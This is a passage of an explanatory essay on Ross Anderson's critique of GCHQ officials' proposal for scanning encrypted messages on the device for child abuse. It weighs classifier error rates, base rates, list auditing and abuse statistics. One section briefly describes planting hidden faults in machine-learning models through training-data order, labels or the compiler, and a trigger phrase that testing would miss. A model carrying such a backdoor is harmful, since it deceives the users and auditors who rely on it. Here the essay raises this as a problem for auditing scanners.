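# Ross Anderson's "Chat Control or Child Protection?" and the dispute over scanning private messages for child abuse

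## The 2022 exchange and the officials' case for scanning on the device

*Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), by Ross Anderson, is a paper about whether governments should be able to make messaging companies search private messages for signs of child sexual abuse. Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge and Edinburgh, wrote it against two draft laws: the EU's Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which its critics call "chat control", and the UK's Online Safety Bill, which became the Online Safety Act in 2023. Both drafts would let authorities require such searches even on services whose encryption prevents the company from reading messages. His immediate purpose was to reply to a paper that two British intelligence officials had published three months earlier.

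The dispute had begun a year earlier, in August 2021, when Apple announced software that would check iPhones for known abuse images. Apple postponed the launch after protests. In *Bugs in our pockets*, a report first released that October, Abelson, Anderson and twelve colleagues (2024) examined the whole idea of searching people's devices. They concluded that it "creates serious security and privacy risks for all society" while helping the police little. Susan Landau (2021), a co-author, stressed in a summary of the same name that little would stop a government from using such a system to search for other kinds of content.

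Levy and Robinson (2022) took the opposite view that July in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, the protective arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Crispin Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, or code-breaking. They wrote that they had found no reason why scanning on the device could not be safe "in many of the situations one will encounter". On 13 October 2022, Anderson announced what he called a detailed rebuttal in *Chatcontrol or Child Protection?* (2022), a post on his research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

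### How scanning works

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the company's server, where the company can open it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients have the keys, so the company can't read the messages it carries. Client-side scanning searches such messages on the "client", meaning the user's own app or device, before encryption or after decryption, when the content is readable.

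Scanning on the device leaves the cipher intact, so people can disagree about whether it "breaks" encryption. But it changes the promise that nobody else gets access to the content unless the sender or a recipient chooses to share it. Levy and Robinson regard that promise as an academic definition, ill suited to mass-market services that already make money from their users' data. In *All Watched Over By Filters Of Loving Grace*, an early critique of their paper, the security engineer Alec Muffett replied that a user may reasonably accept advertising and still want the content of messages kept private.

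The software can look for abuse in two ways. Hash matching reduces an image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that child-protection charities have already confirmed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most platforms use perceptual hashes such as PhotoDNA, which give near-identical pictures near-identical fingerprints, so a resized copy still matches. Hash matching can find only copies of known images. The second method uses a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates whether content belongs to a category such as nudity or grooming (gaining a child's trust in order to abuse them). A classifier can flag new images and conversations, but it makes more mistakes than hash matching, and Anderson based much of his case on those mistakes.

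Anderson argued that compulsory scanning would do children little good and some harm. He said that software that scans text for grooming makes too many errors to be used on billions of messages a day. Violence against children comes mostly from relatives and other people nearby, so protection depends on social workers, teachers and local police, and on children getting a prompt answer when they report something. He called the idea of replacing all those people with artificial intelligence "magical thinking". In his view, searching everyone's messages without suspicion also breaches human-rights law, however effective it is. He did not reject every tool on the phone, however. He wrote that an abuse alarm under the user's own control "might well be lawful", though it assumes that the user can reach a moderator.

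### Why the officials want access to content

Levy and Robinson start with how companies detect abuse on services without end-to-end encryption. The company's servers compare images with the list of known material and can analyse text for signs of grooming. A moderator usually looks at whatever the software flags. The company then reports it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), since most large platforms are American, and NCMEC passes British cases to the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA). Once a service adopts end-to-end encryption, its servers have no images to compare, so this check stops. Levy and Robinson link the reports to arrests and to children whom the authorities protected, citing figures from which Anderson draws quite different conclusions.

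The officials also thought that the argument over Apple had focused too narrowly on offenders sending one another known images, which is one of seven harms on their list. The others are children consensually sharing intimate pictures of themselves; viral sharing, in which people pass on an abuse image out of outrage or as a bad joke; grooming; conversation between two offenders; conversation in groups of offenders; and the live streaming of abuse for payment. They separate these because the remedies differ. Two teenagers who exchange pictures have technically broken British law, but they need advice and help in stopping the pictures from spreading, and the police can close such a case without criminalising them. For viral sharing, the officials want quick removal and a message to those who passed the image on. Paid streaming leaves a money trail that investigators can follow. In grooming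 cases, the aim is to reach the child while the conversation is still going on.

Anderson welcomed the wider scope but objected to how Levy and Robinson sorted the harms. Three of the seven categories concern offenders communicating with one another, which he thought reflected the outlook of criminal and national-security investigators. He would have started from the harm done to children, and preferred to read the initials CSAM as "Crimes of Sexual violence Against Minors". His objection has force, although Levy and Robinson say they sorted the harms by technical characteristics to see which tool suits which platform. A list made for that purpose is a poor guide to which harm a government should spend money on first.

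Levy and Robinson think it "ridiculous" for a large service to offer no way of reporting abuse, but they do not think user reports are enough, because reporting puts the onus on the victim. A child may feel ashamed, or fear the abuser, the police or the family's reaction, and may not recognise the abuse until after it has harmed them. Nobody will report an exchange between two willing offenders. Anderson read the evidence on reporting more hopefully, and wanted the law to make companies respond properly to reports.

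The other alternative is metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when, much of which a company can see even on an encrypted service. In the most carefully argued part of their paper, the officials make the case against relying on it, using the example of a system Facebook built to find spam and fake accounts. Such accounts must reach many people to be useful, which leaves a pattern, whereas the abuse of a child may involve only a few contacts. The system also learns from examples labelled by human reviewers, who usually can't tell what to label without seeing the content.

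Even a good score would be of little use to the police. In the officials' words, it would amount to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", without reasons or evidence. They doubt that a judge would authorise a search on that basis. If one did, the surveillance, home search or arrest that followed would be much more intrusive than a moderator reading part of one conversation. Police could instead break into the suspect's phone, but that supports a market in undisclosed software flaws, which makes everyone less secure. Unlike a probability score, the content of messages can also clear a suspect.

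Anderson made a limited defence of metadata. He pointed out that when a victim of bullying with intimate images comes forward, she already has the images, but her teacher or a local officer lacks the record of who sent what to whom. This is right, but it applies only after someone has made a report, so it does not address the officials' worry about victims who stay silent.

### The hypothetical service

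Besides stating principles, Levy and Robinson described an imaginary social media service with end-to-end encrypted messages and followed a grooming case through it. They insisted that the example only illustrates what is possible, and that the paper is neither government policy nor a list of requirements.

Before any conversation starts, the company uses metadata to close the most blatantly suspicious accounts. The officials expect this to catch a minority. After that, most of the work moves to the child's phone, in roughly this order:

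1. A language model on the phone assesses the conversation. If it finds signs of grooming, it warns the child, and not the other person, and suggests reporting the conversation to a moderator. At this stage nothing leaves the phone unless the child decides to send it. Where the signs are ambiguous, the app keeps a record of the risk and takes it into account later.
2. When someone sends an image, the phone submits it in encrypted form to several servers, which jointly compute its fingerprint and compare it with the list of known abuse images. None of them sees the picture. The company learns that an account sent a listed image, but not which one; the charities learn which image, but not who sent it. If there is a match, the app sends the conversation to moderators automatically, ends it, and tells the child why.
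3. If the image is sexual but not on the list, a nudity detector on the phone comes into play. It warns a user who is about to send such a picture, and can prompt the child to report the conversation. The company could go further and make it very hard for a child's account to send nude images at all.
4. A further language model looks for threats and coercion. If it finds them, the app stops the conversation unless the child chooses to reopen it, and urges the child strongly to report.

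If a moderator then decides that an offence is likely, the relevant charity passes both the content and the metadata to the police. The checks on the child's phone still run even if the other person has tampered with their own phone, because the child has no reason to disable the protection.

The most attractive feature of this design is the user's control over it, but that control has limits. A match with a known image already overrides the child's choice. Elsewhere in the paper, Levy and Robinson would also let the app refer a conversation without asking anyone if a classifier finds, with high confidence, that the text shows a child in imminent danger, such as when an offender is making immediate plans to meet a child. This is understandable, since a warning that the child ignores may be worth nothing in such a case. But an app that sends a user's conversation to the company without asking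 her is conducting a search, not just helping her as a warning would, and most of Anderson's objections are to the searching.

Levy and Robinson acknowledge that warning a child about an innocent friend implicitly accuses the friend, and they ask for more research on how this would affect young people.

Grooming is also the easiest case for the officials. They concede that scanning is weaker when both people in a conversation are offenders, since neither wants the protection, and they did not work out a service for that harm. Their only other full example is viral sharing, where they suggest that limits on forwarding, together with nudity and age detectors that prompt people to report, might be enough. They are unsure how much matching known images on the device would add. The detailed support for the measure at the centre of the Apple dispute therefore comes mainly from the grooming example.

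### Two safeguards

Levy and Robinson rely on human review in stages to catch false alarms. A company moderator examines what the software has flagged. If it looks illegal, NCMEC's staff assess it again, and the national police agency then decides what to do. They add that the same stages protect users against a corrupted list, because a charity that secretly added other pictures to it would still have to get them past the company's moderator. They mention that a few companies leave the moderator out, and users of those services would lose that protection.

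The other safeguard is meant to prevent tampering with the list. Users cannot see which images a set of fingerprints stands for, so a government might have political pictures added without anyone noticing. The officials propose a Merkle tree. To build one, a computer hashes every image on the list, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single short value, the root, remains. Adding, removing or altering even one image produces a different root. The charities would agree on a common list and publish its root. The system would tie every query to that root, so that a query against an altered list would fail, and independent auditors would inspect the images on the list.

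The root proves only that the list in use is the one the charities published. To establish whether that list holds only abuse images, auditors must look at pictures that the law forbids almost everyone to possess. Levy and Robinson believe that these legal barriers can be overcome "relatively easily", but do not say how, and the charities do not yet keep a common list. The scheme is also hard to extend to the language models. One could publish a fingerprint of a model too, but no auditor could tell from it which conversations the model will flag. The officials say that cryptographic audit of such automatic referrals should be possible, but leave the design to others.

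### Backers, critics and the missing reply

The officials' paper drew support within days. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Encryption Vs. Privacy* (2022), Hany Farid, an image-analysis expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the choice between privacy and children's safety false, because people already let software scan their devices for viruses and spam. He urged Apple to go ahead with its plan after all. The foundation, a British charity that identifies and lists abuse images, also backed the paper. Its head of policy, Mike Tunks, conceded that no existing technology could detect abuse material in end-to-end encrypted services, but said the officials had set out some ways to do it.

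Farid's comparison is not quite exact, because a virus scanner protects the device's owner, while a scanner for abuse images may report the owner. Levy and Robinson answer that some antivirus and anti-fraud tools already incriminate the people whose devices they run on. Michael Veale, a specialist in digital rights at University College London, worried that other countries would use the same technology to demand scanning for political material or links to abortion clinics, according to Computer Weekly's *GCHQ experts back scanning of encrypted phone messages to fight child abuse*.

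The Internet Watch Foundation has since settled on a narrower proposal. In October 2025 it sent EU policymakers a paper on what it calls upload prevention, according to MLex's *CSAM detection can coexist with encryption, UK foundation tells EU lawmakers* (2025). Before sending a file, the app compares its hash with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images and blocks any match. The app uses no language model and does not try to recognise new images, so the proposal avoids the most error-prone part of the officials' design but gives up their main remedy for grooming. The foundation presents it as compatible with encryption. heise online's *Missing Link* objects that it is in principle client-side scanning under another name, which is correct on the usual definition. On its campaign page, *How Upload Prevention Protects Children Online*, the foundation asks the EU to adopt its regulation with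 encrypted services included, and Ofcom, the British regulator, to keep reviewing what is technically feasible.

Levy and Robinson left it to others to weigh the overall benefits and risks, and pointed to REPHRAIN, a British research centre that was preparing an evaluation of prototype tools for a government-funded programme. However, Signal (2023), which runs an encrypted messenger, counted REPHRAIN's assessment among the expert warnings against scanning in a letter to the peer Lord Bethell, and cited Anderson's paper for alternatives.

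Anderson thanked Levy, among others, for comments on his draft, adding that not everyone he thanked agreed with him. As far as the public record shows, neither Levy nor Robinson published an answer. Their only published response to his objection that the software makes too many errors is therefore the argument he was attacking, that human moderators will catch the errors. Anderson died on 28 March 2024, aged 67 (Beresford, 2024).

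## Anderson's case that the software makes too many errors

Levy and Robinson rely on moderators to catch the software's mistakes, which works only if there are few enough for them to review. Anderson argued that scanning private text would produce far too many. His research group had long searched messages for extremism, fraud and spam, and he wrote that software judging by text alone rarely gets its error rate much below 5–10%. In his view, a filter for a modern messaging service needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% to be deployable and 0.001% to be effective. People in the EU send and receive about 10 billion messages a day, so even at 0.001%, moderators would get 100,000 false alarms daily, about as many alerts as the NCA handles in a year.

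### Why rare crimes produce false alarms

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that a detector wrongly flags. A moderator, who sees only flagged items, cares more about precision, the share of flagged items that truly are what the detector looks for. Precision depends on the false-positive rate, on recall (the share of true cases that the detector catches) and on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everything scanned:

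precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of the 10 billion daily messages are grooming (one in a million) and that the detector catches 80% of them.

| False-positive rate | Grooming messages caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | 500 million | 0.0016% |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 1 million | 0.8% |
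| 0.001% | 8,000 | 100,000 | 7% |

Even at the error rate Anderson called effective, about 13 of every 14 flagged messages would be innocent. At an error rate of 5%, a moderator would read about 62,500 flagged messages to find one case of grooming.

The officials, Levy and Robinson, use the same reasoning against artificial intelligence that sees only metadata. Facebook's system for finding spam and fake accounts could run at a precision of 95% while catching half of them, on a platform where about 5% of accounts were abusive, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 0.14%. If only one account in 10,000 belonged to a child abuser, and a system performed equally well at finding them, about 3.5% of the accounts it flagged would belong to abusers. The officials expected it to perform worse than that. They did not apply this test to their own proposal, a language model that reads messages,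 although it has to find the same rare crime.

The base rate also depends on whose messages the software scans, and Anderson's totals assume that it scans everyone's. Suppose a service scanned only children's conversations with new contacts, and that these made up 1% of traffic but contained all the grooming in the example. A false-positive rate of 0.001% would then produce 1,000 false alarms a day, and precision would rise to 89%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, precision would still be only 0.16%. Narrowing the search helps a great deal if the detector is already very accurate. It also requires the service to identify which users are children, and the officials report that platforms find this hard.

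### The Commission's ten per cent

Anderson accused the European Commission, which proposed the regulation, of miscalculating the number of false alarms. In June 2022 the Commission gave the member states an internal document, which the German news site netzpolitik.org later published. By his account, the Commission expected 10% false positives and calculated this as 10% of a million true hits. He thought the 10% should apply to every message processed. That would mean a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers.

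Other accounts of the leak suggest a different reading. Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who opposed the law, wrote in the press release *Leak on chat control* that the Commission expected one in ten of the conversations flagged by the software to be innocent. heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* gives the same estimate as 90% accuracy. If one flagged conversation in ten is innocent, precision is 90%, and the number of false alarms is a tenth of the flagged conversations. On this reading, the Commission's method was sound, and Anderson mistook a statement about precision for a false-positive rate.

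He had made the same slip with his own group's results. In *Text mining is harder than you think*, a blog post from earlier in 2022, Anderson recalled that in 2018 the group had put the precision of its hate-speech detector at about 92%. He took the remaining 8% to be its false-alarm rate and estimated "maybe a billion false alarms" in 10 billion messages. But a precision of 92% means that 8% of flagged messages are innocent. His calculation needs the share of innocent messages that the software flags, which can't be worked out from precision alone.

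This does not make the Commission's 90% believable, because precision measured on one collection of messages does not carry over to another with a different base rate. A detector that catches 80% of grooming and wrongly flags 5% of innocent messages has a precision of 94% on a test set that is half grooming, but 0.0016% on the traffic in the table. To keep 90% on that traffic, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent message in 11 million. Computer Weekly's *EU plans to police child abuse raise fresh fears over encryption* reports that a leaked draft of the regulation relied on Microsoft's claim of an 88% success rate for grooming detection. Neither percentage means much unless the reader knows how common grooming was in the material tested. In its defence, the Commission points to its impact assessment, which describes at least eight existing tools and, the Commission says, fully shares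 their accuracy rates.

Breyer estimated that, if a tenth of reports were wrong, companies would wrongly disclose more than 3 million chats and photos a year. He based this on the 29 million reports that companies were already making, though most of the dispute over the 10% concerned grooming. A billion false alarms a day would be more than 100,000 times his estimate. According to his summary of the leak, the Commission also confirmed that companies would not have to check the software's reports before sending them on. This matters more to the officials' case, because the company moderator is the first of the human checks on which Levy and Robinson rely.

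### How well can software recognise grooming?

Anderson cited his group's collection of posts from extremist forums in support of his 5–10% figure. In the earlier blog post, he reported that the more complex models of 2022, built on Google's language model BERT, were not significantly better at detecting hate speech than the group's 2018 software, and were often worse. Language models have improved greatly since, so his range describes the software of that time, not the limit of what software can do now. However, a scanner on a phone has to be small enough to run there, and Levy and Robinson accept that this will affect its performance.

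Detecting grooming also differs from detecting hate speech, because grooming develops over a conversation, which gives the software more to go on, while a hateful post can often stand alone. As evidence on grooming, the officials cited a 2019 study by Patrick Bours (Anderson misspells the surname as "Brours") and Halvor Kulsrud, and concluded from it that "fairly accurate identification" might be possible. Anderson examined the study, which used two sets of conversations. One contrasted sexual chats between adults with ordinary chats. In the other, adults pretended to groom other adults who were posing as children. The software needed between 26 and 161 messages, on average, before it raised an alarm, and it had learned to look for endearments and crude sexual phrases.

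None of this was real grooming of a real child. Anderson concluded that there was no evidence the method would work on real traffic. That seems right, because software that can tell sexual talk from small talk may still fail to tell a groomer from a teenager's boyfriend or girlfriend. A warning that comes after 161 messages may also come too late.

The study does reveal a weakness in Anderson's totals. He multiplied an error rate by the number of messages, but a system of this kind judges conversations as they build up, so a thousand messages between two friends do not give it a thousand independent chances to be wrong. His totals for a conversation-based system are therefore probably too high. It is hard to work out by how much, because a long friendship still gives the system more chances to be wrong than a short one.

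Error rates can also differ between languages. Anderson cited reports that Facebook's filters had caught about a quarter of hate speech in English but closer to 2% in Arabic. A law for the whole EU would need detectors that work in all its languages, and a good score in English would not show that they do.

### Known images

Hash matching is a much easier task, because the software compares each image with a fixed list. Levy and Robinson say they know of large private tests in which PhotoDNA made about one false match in 50 billion and found more than 99% of listed images with ordinary alterations. If people sent 10 billion images a day, that rate would produce about one false match every five days. Anderson's argument about error rates is weak against hash matching, and he aimed it chiefly at text scanning.

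The tests behind the officials' figure assumed that nobody was trying to fool the software. The officials acknowledge that current perceptual hashes are widely vulnerable to deliberate attack, although they know of no real attack in more than a decade of use. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the working database because they have no access to it. The industry also quotes a rate of one in a trillion, but Wilde (2026) points out in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that this rate has no published method. Still, even if PhotoDNA's error rate were a thousand times higher than the officials say, it would wrongly flag only about 200 of those 10 billion images a day.

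Anderson objected to how the officials used this number. They compared PhotoDNA with Facebook's system to show how poor machine learning is, but PhotoDNA looks for known images, while Facebook's system looks for new material. He said the fair comparison was with the language models the officials wanted to put on phones.

### Warnings that only the child sees

The officials' best answer to false alarms is to warn only the child, so that a mistaken warning doesn't lead the company or the police to suspect anyone. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a child who exchanged 100 messages a day would see a false warning about once in three years, which seems tolerable. At 5%, the child would see five a day and soon stop reading them. Levy and Robinson call this "warning fatigue" and say that prompts must be reasonably reliable to avoid it. Their design therefore still needs an accurate model, though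 it need not be as accurate as one used to report people to the police.

Anderson would accept such an alarm only if the child could reach a moderator. Companies pay each time a moderator steps into a conversation, and he said they all try to limit that cost. He wrote that users' complaints already reveal blackmail over intimate images more often than scanning does, and that companies often handle those complaints badly. A warning would do little good if it urged a child to fill in a report form that nobody answered. This is an objection to how companies behave, and a law could require them to do better.

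His concession does not cover cases where the officials would let the app refer a conversation without asking. In those cases, a false alarm again exposes a private conversation to a stranger.

### Can anyone audit the model?

Auditors can check a list of abuse images one by one, but a trained model contains no such list. It decides what to flag using numerical weights learned from its training examples, and if those examples are secret, outsiders cannot know what the model learned from them. Anderson found it hard to see how anyone could trust a text scanner trained on secret examples.

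Anderson wrote that someone could tamper with such a model through its training data, the labels people give the data, the order in which the model receives the data, or the software that runs it. He and his colleagues had shown that changing the order alone could corrupt a model. In another paper, which he described on the blog, they planted a hidden fault through the compiler, which turns a model's code into something a computer can run. He concluded that a trustworthy model needs assurance at each of these points.

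Levy and Robinson reply that people can test the models, and that the child decides whether a moderator sees the conversation. Testing would show whether a model often mistakes ordinary chat for grooming, but it would be much less likely to expose a fault triggered only by one secret phrase, because the tester would have to think of that phrase. The child's control is the stronger answer, since a tampered model that can only show warnings is of little use for spying. But that answer fails where the software refers conversations automatically.

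There is also a good reason to keep the training data secret. Publishing real grooming conversations would harm the children in them again. The officials assume that NCMEC would look after this data. Anderson asked who would look after the data for a model that detects terrorist recruitment, which the British bill also targeted.

### What a false alarm can do

Anderson called the claim that moderators can deal with false positives "simply wrong", because neither the agencies nor the companies suffer much when they accuse an innocent person. His example was a father who photographed his toddler son's swollen genitals at a nurse's request and sent the picture to their doctor, who prescribed antibiotics. The man's phone also uploaded the picture automatically to Google, which classified it as abuse and suspended his accounts. The police visited and cleared him, but the father still did not have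 his accounts back when Anderson wrote, two months after The New York Times reported the case. Human review spared him a prosecution but did not undo Google's own penalty, which Levy and Robinson's stages of review do not take into account.

Anderson expected companies to act on weak evidence. A 60% probability that someone was grooming a child would meet the civil standard of proof, and a company that ignored such a result from its scanner might be liable. Phoning the child to check costs money, so he thought the company would more likely close the suspect's account, and perhaps the accounts of family and friends.

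His other example, Operation Ore, was the first wave of prosecutions for illegal abuse images. It swept up many innocent men whose card details fraudsters had used to pay for the material. Courts wrongly convicted some of them, and at least one innocent man killed himself. The case is better evidence against relying on human review, since investigators and courts had examined these men and still got some cases wrong. It provides no evidence about the software's error rates because no classifier was at fault. Anderson wanted the convictions reopened and opposed expanding scanning until the agencies could deal effectively with false positives.

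### Results from prototypes and working systems

The British government paid for five prototypes to test some of the officials' hopes, and the research centre REPHRAIN evaluated them. According to Anderson, one prototype looked for known images, another combined a profanity filter with image scanning, and the other three detected nudity. Only the first team had access to real abuse images for training or testing, and he judged its controls against false positives and malicious accusations inadequate. He wrote that none of the five came close to "reasonable requirements for efficacy and privacy". Anderson is an opponent of scanning, and he was judging early prototypes. None of them was a language model for detecting grooming, so the evaluation neither supports nor weakens his 5–10% figure.

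Systems already in use should provide better evidence, and the temporary EU law that lets companies scan unencrypted messages requires them to report their error rates. For 2021, only LinkedIn did so in the required form, according to EDRi (2024), a network of digital-rights groups. LinkedIn's software flagged 75 items, and human reviewers confirmed 31 as abuse material. EDRi calls this a false-positive rate of 59%, but 59% is the share of flagged items that were wrong, which means the precision was 41%. EDRi also contrasts the 59% with the Commission's claim of 99.9% accuracy. The two figures conflict only if the Commission meant accuracy among flagged items, because a detector can classify 99.9% of all items correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

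Later figures are not much clearer. Breyer reviewed the European Commission's latest report on voluntary scanning, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). Microsoft told the Commission that its data were "insufficient to calculate an error rate". The social app Yubo reported error rates of 20% in 2023 and 13% in 2024 for new abuse images and grooming. If these are also shares of flagged items, Yubo's precision rose from 80% to 87%, close to the Commission's 90%.

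A working system can reach such precision because the company chooses how sure the software must be before it flags anything. Levy and Robinson say that companies set their classifiers strictly to achieve this. A strict setting puts fewer innocent people under suspicion but misses more abuse, and the figures from LinkedIn and Yubo do not show how much is missed. Anderson's figure of a billion false alarms a day is therefore a poor forecast, since no company would run a scanner at that setting. His figure of 100,000 a day is correct for any detector that wrongly flags 0.001% of 10 billion messages. It is not known whether a grooming detector can reach that rate and still catch enough cases to be worth the intrusion.

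Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, thinks no one can ever establish the accuracy of detectors for unknown material, because no one can assemble a representative sample of unidentified material. This is true of the cases a detector misses, which reviewers could find only by reading large numbers of unflagged private messages. But the claim is too strong for false alarms, because reviewers can check what the software flags, count the mistakes and divide by the number of innocent items scanned.

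She also reports the most recent German figures. Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia tested research classifiers on images from devices that police had already seized, and found false-positive rates of 5–7%, with flowers among the things flagged. These rates are close to Anderson's range, but partly by coincidence, because the classifiers look at pictures and their makers accept more false alarms in order to miss less evidence.

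In 2024 the same office declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to it had done nothing wrong. Hijackers had used their social media accounts to post abuse material. The detection software had identified the images correctly, so these cases would not count as false positives, but a prosecutor still had to read each referral before dropping it.

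## Anderson's case for local and social protection

Anderson's other main argument is that children's safety depends mainly on the people near them, which would hold even if the scanning software never made a mistake. He started from the harm children suffer rather than from what investigators can detect. He wrote that the most common kind of abuse is simple neglect. About 100,000 children a year die by homicide worldwide, and the typical killer is the mother's partner. He expected sexual violence to follow a similar pattern, in which case searching everyone's messages would miss most of it.

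### Who abuses children

For abuse with an online element, Anderson relied on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Survivors' Survey*, which 150 people had answered by July 2017. All had suffered abuse that someone recorded. According to Anderson's summary, 85% were female, and for 87% the abuse began before the age of 12. The main abuser was usually a family member (82%) when several people took part, and a lone abuser was a relative about half the time. The others were typically local people in positions of trust, such as clergy, doctors or teachers.

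These figures may not hold for victims in general, because respondents volunteered through an open link. A website about organised abuse shared the link with its readers in *Survey for adult survivors of child sexual abuse imagery* (2016), and later reported in *Canadian survey finds child pornography often manufactured in organised groups* that over half of the respondents had suffered organised abuse. By contrast, fewer than 4% of the sexual offences against children that police in England and Wales recorded in 2024 involved more than one suspect. The respondents were also adults in 2017, so abuse that began before they were 12 began before 2011, when few children had smartphones. The survey has continued, and over 400 survivors had answered by September 2024, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

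*The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (Karsna and Cain, 2026) analyses a much better sample from the 2024 Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which about 25,000 randomly chosen adults answered questions about childhood abuse privately on a tablet. Of these, 9.1% reported sexual abuse. A third of the victims named a stranger, mostly for offences without contact such as indecent exposure. The next most common answers were friends (14%) and family friends (11%). Only 5.4% named someone they had met online, and the figure was 1% among those who reported rape or another penetrative assault by an adult.

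This supports Anderson's view that the most serious abuse comes mainly from people the child already knows, but it gives less support to his emphasis on the family. He called the mother's partner the typical abuser in his summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, but only 4.4% of victims in the Crime Survey named their mother's partner, and 3.8% named their father. Two-fifths said that another child had taken part, a finding that neither Anderson nor the officials stressed.

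However, the survey covers adults of all ages, most of whom grew up without smartphones. Among women aged 18–24, 18% reported abuse without contact, compared with 10% of those aged 25–34. At least 42% of the child sexual offences that police recorded in 2024 had an online element, up seven percentage points from the year before. Where police recorded the suspect's relationship to the child, 35% of suspects in online offences were strangers, about twice the share for all offences. Karsna and Cain also describe an American survey of people aged 18–28 in which adding questions about online abuse raised the share reporting any sexual abuse from 13.5% to 21.7%. Anderson is probably still right that a minority of abuse begins online, but that minority is larger than he had reason to think in 2022.

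Sextortion, or blackmail with a threat to publish intimate images, is part of the growth. A global review cited by Karsna and Cain found that about 5% of children experience it, but the underlying research ended in 2021, before image generators became widely available. Software can now turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, so a child can face blackmail without having taken an intimate picture. In *Children Are Not the Enemy*, Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues (2026) cite the case of Basant Khaled, a 17-year-old Egyptian who died by suicide in 2022 after a young man she had rejected allegedly blackmailed her with doctored photographs. Lists of known images can't be used to identify a new fake. This supports using software that can recognise new material, but it also supports Anderson's remedy of removing images quickly when a victim complains.

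### From reports to arrests

Levy and Robinson thought that the usual headline figure, the number of reports reaching NCMEC, gave little useful information on its own. They followed the reports for 2021 down to what happened in Britain:

| 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC, worldwide | 29.4 million |
| Reports NCMEC sent to the NCA | 102,842 |
| Reports the NCA passed to local police for investigation | 20,038 |
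| People whom police arrested or interviewed voluntarily | over 6,500 |
| Children whom the authorities "safeguarded" | over 8,700 |

Much of the first number comes from repeated reports of the same material. *The Shapeshifting Crypto Wars* (Landau, 2023) reports that when Facebook examined two months of its own reports, over 90% concerned content identical or very similar to something already reported, and half came from six videos. In Ireland, police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020 and could act on 409. Another 471 turned out not to be abuse material, but the police kept the suspects' details.

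The officials take the last two rows of the table as evidence that the authorities confronted serious harm, a significant part of it online abuse. But those rows count arrests and protective measures for child abuse offences in the same year, so they do not simply continue the rows above. The officials admit that they cannot yet connect individual reports with convictions. A report may open a new case or add evidence to an existing one. Anderson also objected to the word "safeguarded", which can mean that the authorities took a child into care, rightly or wrongly, or that a parent accepted a caution.

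Anderson estimated that the NCA's reports led to about 750 prosecutions for indecent images, "well under 3%" of the 27,233 such prosecutions in 2019. He doesn't show his calculation, but a footnote gives a charge rate of about 12% for investigations of child sexual abuse, and 12% of 6,500 people is 780.

The comparison fails because it sets 750 people against 27,233 offences, and one defendant can face many charges. Anderson took the 27,233 from Karsna and Kelly's *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (2021), an earlier edition of the same review. The review gives 2,619 defendants for child abuse images in 2019, and 750 people would be about 29% of them, ten times Anderson's share.

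The 750 is doubtful too. The 12% is a share of investigations, including those in which police never identified a suspect, so it is probably too low for people already arrested or interviewed. Applying it to the 20,038 referrals instead gives about 2,400 prosecutions, nearly as many as all the image defendants in 2019. That figure is no more reliable, since several referrals may concern one person. The published data are not enough to determine whether the reports contributed to under a third of image prosecutions or to most of them.

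Anderson added that prosecutions had fallen since 2016, but they have risen again. In 2024 the courts dealt with 10,791 defendants for child sexual abuse offences, the most in 20 years, and 42% of those prosecutions were for images, according to Karsna and Cain. Such counts depend on police effort as well as the amount of crime, so neither trend is a good measure of how many children suffer abuse.

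Anderson also used sentencing figures to argue for local policing. Graeme Biggar, the head of the NCA, complained that eight in ten people convicted over abuse images avoided immediate prison, and the agency called for tougher sentences, as Dodd reported in *Eight in 10 convicted in UK over child abuse images avoid prison*. Anderson instead argued in *Grasping at straw*, a later post on Light Blue Touchpaper, that if 80% of these men did not deserve prison, the Treasury should cut at least 160 of the 200 NCA staff who trace them and give each of the 43 local police forces three or four more officers. He said frontline police agreed that image offences took too much effort away from crimes such as child rape.

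Courts treat image offences as less serious. Image offences made up 46% of convictions for child sexual abuse in 2024, but only 6% of the people in prison for such abuse were there for images, partly because sentences for contact offences are longer. An investigation that ends in a light sentence may still be worthwhile, because police who arrest a man over images may find that he is also abusing a child. Anderson accepted that this occasionally happens. Its frequency would matter more to his argument than the length of the sentence, but the officials could not say how often it happens.

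He also cited a German study that treated a change in police powers as a natural experiment on whether surveillance helps. For about two years, until 2010, German police could use stored records that should have made it easier to link internet addresses to suspects. Swiss police had such records before and after the Germans did, while Sweden kept none. By Anderson's account, Hans-Jörg Albrecht and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg found that the records did not deter offenders, help solve crimes or increase convictions. This is a good reason to doubt confident promises about new powers. But national crime statistics would show only a fairly large effect, and two years is a short time. The records also contained no messages or images, so the study is only indirect evidence about scanning.

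### Alice and Bob

Anderson's best illustration is a hypothetical case about Alice and Bob, two 16-year-olds at the same school. They have a relationship, which is lawful in Britain at that age, and then break up. Bob makes an ambiguous remark about an intimate video of Alice, she replies angrily, and the next day the video is online. Three friends, Carol, Dave and Eve, comment on it. Alice is so embarrassed that she changes schools, which may prevent her from getting the grades she needs for university.

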